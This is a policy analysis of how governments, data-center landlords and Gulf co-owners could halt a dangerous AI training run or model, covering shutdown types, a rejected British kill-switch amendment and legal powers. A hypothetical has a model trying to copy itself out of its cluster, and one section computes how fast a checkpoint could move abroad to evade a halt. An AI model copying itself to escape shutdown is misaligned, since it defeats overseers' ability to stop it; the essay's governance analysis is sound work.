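To stop a dangerous AI system, an overseer might need to end a training run, withdraw a finished model from use, power down a cluster of chips, or cut off a whole site's electricity. Only cutting off the site's electricity normally requires the cooperation of the data center's landlord, the company in which a Gulf fund is most likely to own a large share.

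### Four kinds of shutdown

The AI company can end a training run within minutes by stopping the software. Runs often stop for ordinary reasons. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Training software regularly saves copies of the model's current state, called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a fault, and a halt therefore destroys little of the work. But the AI company could also use the checkpoints to restart the run later or on other chips, so an order to stop would need to cover them too.

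The main cost is idle equipment. At Abilene's prices, the computing equipment in a 200-megawatt cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about $5.4 billion. If they last five years, each idle day wastes:

$5.4 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $3 million

The developer would lose less if it could use the chips for something else, such as serving an older model.

Withdrawing a finished model is also quick. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the company switched both models off for everyone on June 12, 2026, because it did not want to sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned after several weeks. Customers who had built products on the models had to do without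 them until then. MGX already owned Anthropic shares, but no public account describes any shareholder as having a part in the decision.

The cluster operator can power down its chips in an orderly way, probably within an hour or so, but every customer on the cluster then loses service. Closing one customer's account is less disruptive and is often sufficient.

A utility can cut a data center's grid power in seconds, but batteries and generators then keep the computers running. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, data centers moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their backup systems almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much power. To turn the computers off, a government would also need the landlord to disable the backup supply.

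| Kind of shutdown | Who can do it | Rough time needed | Who bears the cost | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a training run | AI company, or the cluster operator by closing the account | Minutes | Mostly the developer | Saved checkpoints |
| Withdrawing a model | AI company | Hours | Everyone who uses the model | Stolen or downloaded copies |
| Powering down a cluster | Cluster operator | Up to a few hours | All customers on the cluster | Copies at other sites |
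| Cutting off a site | Landlord and utility together | Minutes if prepared, a day or more if generators keep running | All tenants, and possibly the grid | Copies at other sites |

### How the idea entered policy

Researchers were studying how to halt AI development before governments took much interest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared several plans for restricting AI development. All of them required substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting chip manufacturing. Most also required tight security to keep copies of models from spreading. Many of the necessary tools were still immature, and the paper urged governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because delay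 would make it harder.

A year later, AI companies' own employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and more joined later. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Notebookcheck, two nonprofits organized the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it after publication.

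The signers did not ask anyone to stop yet. They worried mostly about AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could afford to slow down alone. Halting work at one company's site would do little about that problem, because its competitors would keep going.

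After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either government could presumably use the channel to warn the other about a system out of control, or to explain why a large data center had gone offline. The channel gives neither government authority over the other's data centers. The Gulf states are not part of it, so the United States would have to contact Abu Dhabi separately.

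On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Permanent human control would seem to require a way to turn a system off, but the British government had rejected a proposal for one less than three months earlier.

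### The British kill switch proposal

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centers under Britain's cybersecurity rules. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the amendment with him, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On June 2, 2026, Sobel told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data center, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records.

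UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in it. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. The amendment would also have required operators of AI data centers to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse a shutdown regularly. Operators who failed to do so would have committed a crime.

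The amendment was narrower than Sobel's description of it. He wanted ministers to be able to act on sufficient evidence that something would go wrong, including during the development of superintelligent AI. But the amendment defined an emergency as an existing compromise of important computer systems, caused at least partly by an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. That definition would not normally cover a model still in training. Ministers could therefore have shut down a released model that was attacking the power grid, but they probably could not have stopped its training beforehand.

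The proposal could also have placed duties on a data center's landlord. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the data centers covered by the bill as facilities that house computers and supply power and cooling. That description would fit a landlord such as Aligned, if it had British sites, at least as well as it fits the cloud company renting from it. A Gulf fund with a veto over the landlord's budget might have objected to buying cut-off equipment, but the landlord would have committed a crime by giving in.

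The Commons debated the bill on June 16. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote. They do not include Sobel's amendment or another that bears directly on Gulf investors. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out the latter, which would have required ministers to count the regulated companies that a foreign state owned "in whole or in part" and assess the risks.

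In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called the kill switch a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government opposed it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because other countries could still develop or misuse the same models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

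This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to stop superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to using the switch against the other danger Sobel described, a cyberattack run from computers in Britain, because turning those computers off could help a great deal.

Ministers did look for narrower powers. In September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October they added an AI clause to the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and make developers test their models. None of this was law by December 5. The bill was due back in the Lords two days later, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business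 Quarter, 2026).

### What the law allows in December 2026

No government in the table has a power written specifically to halt a training run, but each has older or broader powers that it might interpret as allowing it to do so.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a training run | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power over a model that is not on the market |
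| Withdraw a model | Export controls can bar foreign users | No specific power | The European Commission can require it under the AI Act |
| Power down a cluster or site | Old emergency laws, untested on AI | Temporary emergency regulations, untested on AI | Mostly left to national law |

The American order of June 2026 came closest to an emergency shutdown. An official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department issued it. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order concerned access by foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. It did not require Anthropic to turn the models off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order.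 Export law would be an awkward basis for stopping a run that endangered Americans and had no foreign users.

The Communications Act lets a president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and courts have never decided whether an AI data center counts as such a facility. A president who ordered a shutdown without a law authorizing it would risk losing in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 when the Supreme Court blocked his seizure of the steel mills.

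Gulf ownership might add to the president's powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A Gulf stake could meet the property requirement, but a dangerous computation run by an American company is hard to describe as a threat from abroad.

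Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a grave emergency. These can ban activities or provide for seizing property, with or without compensation, and they lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them. Sobel was right that no dedicated switch exists, but ministers do have some power to act. They would have to write the rules during the crisis, and operators would not have rehearsed how to follow them.

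The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. An overseer that wanted to shut down the data center itself or cut its power would mostly have to turn to the country where the data center is located.

### What a co-owner could do about an order

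No known case or study applies the law on co-owners to an AI shutdown, so the discussion here of how it would apply is analysis based on ordinary company, finance and treaty law.

#### Vetoes, loans and guarantees

Shareholders' agreements usually list "reserved matters", decisions the company can't take without a particular investor's consent. These might include the budget, large leases, major lawsuits and closing part of the business. A landlord that must obey an order isn't making such a decision, so it doesn't need its investors' consent.

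A reserved matter can even help the government. If starting a large lawsuit requires the Gulf fund's consent, the fund can stop the landlord from challenging the order in court.

Lenders have a similar position. A loan contract often requires the landlord's income to exceed its debt payments by a set margin. Suppose the landlord collects $300 million a year in rent after expenses and owes $220 million in debt payments, and the contract requires a ratio of at least 1.2. The landlord then needs:

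1.2 × $220 million = $264 million

The landlord could lose $36 million, or about 44 days of rent, before it broke the contract. The lenders could not forbid a shutdown, but a long one might let them demand early repayment or take over the site. A landlord's managers would therefore have good reason to hesitate before closing a site voluntarily.

Service guarantees to tenants create the same hesitation. They usually permit about five minutes of downtime a year, so one day without power would use up about 270 years' allowance. Contracts commonly excuse a party that has to obey a government order, but they may not excuse a landlord who turned off the power because an official phoned and asked. The landlord would therefore want a written order that cites a law.

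#### Compensation

American courts do not always award compensation when the government closes a business. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to shut to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed them nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines. A temporary halt at a data center looks fairly similar. If officials took over the cluster and used it themselves, the owners would have a much better claim.

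Sobel's amendment would have let the High Court order compensation where officials had used force or similar powers after a suspected offense. An operator that obeyed would have had no express route to payment under the amendment. Only the "operator or provider" could apply, so a fund that merely held shares in the operator would have had to rely on the company to do so.

Foreign investors can sometimes use a treaty instead. France signed an investment treaty with the UAE in 1991, and Britain signed one in 1992. Such treaties commonly protect shareholdings and let investors take the host government to arbitration over unfair treatment or seizure without compensation. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. A Gulf fund might try to invest through a company in a country that has one with the United States, although many treaties exclude shell companies.

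A short, well-founded shutdown would probably survive a treaty claim. In 2016 arbitrators rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's rules for cigarette packs, partly because states may regulate in good faith to protect public health. Rulings on emergency measures are less predictable. After Argentina's financial collapse, one panel refused to accept the crisis as a defense against the American investor CMS, while another panel, applying the same treaty, accepted it for part of the period in a case brought by LG&E. A government that closed only the data centers with Gulf shareholders would greatly strengthen those shareholders' case.

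#### Sovereign immunity

State immunity, which usually prevents a country from being sued in another country's courts, would do little to protect a data center. An American company that leases out a data center does not become part of a foreign state when a Gulf fund buys a third of the company. The fund itself might qualify for immunity, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act removes that protection in lawsuits based on commercial activity in the United States. In 1992 the Supreme Court treated Argentina's government bonds as commercial based on the type of transaction, regardless of the state's reasons for it. Leasing out buildings is more clearly commercial. British and French courts also distinguish commercial acts from acts of government.

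A fund that wants to bring an investment claim under a treaty benefits from presenting itself as an ordinary commercial investor, but doing so weakens its argument for immunity, which depends on its being part of a state.

### An order to halt a run at an American campus

In a hypothetical case, a Gulf fund owns 34 percent of an American data center landlord. The fund appoints two of the landlord's six directors and can veto its budget, large leases and major lawsuits. A cloud company rents the site and has installed 100,000 chips there, and an American developer is using them to train a model. The fund owns no part of the cloud company.

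Suppose Congress has given a federal regulator the power to stop dangerous runs, as some pending bills might, and the developer's in-house evaluators report that the model has been trying to copy itself out of the cluster.

1. The regulator orders the developer to end the run and lock up the checkpoints. The developer can comply within minutes. The fund has no say, even if it also owns a few percent of the developer.
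2. If the developer refuses, the regulator orders the cloud company to close the account and disconnect the chips from the network. The fund has no say here either.
3. The regulator asks the landlord for its power readings to check that the chips have stopped. The landlord's managers can supply them under the order. A director from the fund may find out, but can't prevent it.
4. If the cloud company has lost control of its own systems, the regulator orders the landlord to cut the power and disable the generators. The fund's vetoes do not apply to a legal duty. Its directors could urge the board to delay, but they hold only two of six votes, and delay could expose the company to penalties.
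5. The utility disconnects the site in case the landlord's equipment fails. The fund has no role in this.
6. After the emergency, the landlord decides whether to sue the government, how to settle with its tenant and whether to pay for a better cut-off system. The fund has a real say in all three decisions.

The fund also had a say years earlier, when the landlord drew up its budget and lease. It could have supported or opposed a remote cut-off and a clause allowing emergency closures. WilmerHale advises data center developers to write security duties into their contracts, which could also include shutdown duties.

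If Congress has not acted, officials would instead have to ask for cooperation. The developer and the cloud company could still agree without consulting the landlord, and Anthropic's quick response in June suggests that a developer under government pressure might do more than it has to. But if officials needed the landlord to cut the power, its board would have to choose to do so voluntarily, which could breach the lease and the loan. The fund might also be able to block that decision, depending on how its veto is worded.

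#### The same order in France

If Mistral were training the dangerous model on the French campus it is planning with MGX and the state bank Bpifrance, the Commission could not order the model withdrawn, because Mistral would never have put it on the market. The French government would have to act under its own law. A 2023 law lets it requisition people, property and services in response to serious threats to the population or the essential activities of the nation, but using that law to stop a training run would be new.

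MGX could have more influence here than in the American case. If the joint venture operates the chips itself, MGX might hold a veto in the company that has to switch them off. A binding French order would override that veto, and MGX could then try to claim compensation under the 1991 treaty. The French government may be harder to persuade than MGX, because it would be stopping a project that the state partly owns and a company it regards as a national champion.

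#### When the work can move to Abu Dhabi

A developer with computing power in both the United States and the UAE could obey a shutdown order at its American site and continue elsewhere. OpenAI, as the first tenant of Stargate UAE, could in theory do this.

Moving the work takes surprisingly little time. If a model has two trillion weights and a checkpoint uses 14 bytes for each, the checkpoint is 28 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

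28 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 2,240 seconds, or 37 minutes

The developer would also need enough suitable chips to be available. The campus's first stage, planned at 200 megawatts, would be just large enough for this run if nobody else were using it.

An American developer operating in Abu Dhabi would still be subject to American law, so an American regulator could order it to stop running a model everywhere and threaten its executives with penalties. The order would need to cover the model wherever it is, not just one cluster. American officials could not enter the data center or cut its power without Emirati help.

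If G42 were training the model itself, an American order would have much less force. This difficulty comes from the UAE's control of a large campus on its own territory and has almost nothing to do with the fund's stake in the American landlord.

### The diplomatic cost

A president might avoid ordering a lawful shutdown for fear of offending a wartime ally and large investor. Sheikh Tahnoun could complain directly to the White House, which ordinary shareholders in a data center's landlord can't do.

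The money at stake in one halt is small, however. In the American example, the tenant would probably go on paying rent if the regulator stopped only the run, because the building would still be available. Even if the regulator closed the whole site for 30 days and the rent stopped, the fund's share of the loss would be:

$300 million × 30/365 × 34% ≈ $8.4 million

An ally is unlikely to break with Washington over that sum, though it might fight hard against a lasting cap on large training runs.

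Where the law is clear, a valid emergency order overrides contracts, including a Gulf fund's shareholders' agreement. An Emirati fund would have little reason to feel singled out if the government explained the rules to investors before they bought, applied them to every owner, and addressed its orders to the developer or the cluster operator whenever possible.

That reply does not work for the campus in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati law governs emergencies. Washington could lose the cooperation it needed by making a clumsy demand. If it responded to a refusal by freezing Emirati assets or stopping chip deliveries, the chips already installed there would keep running in the meantime.
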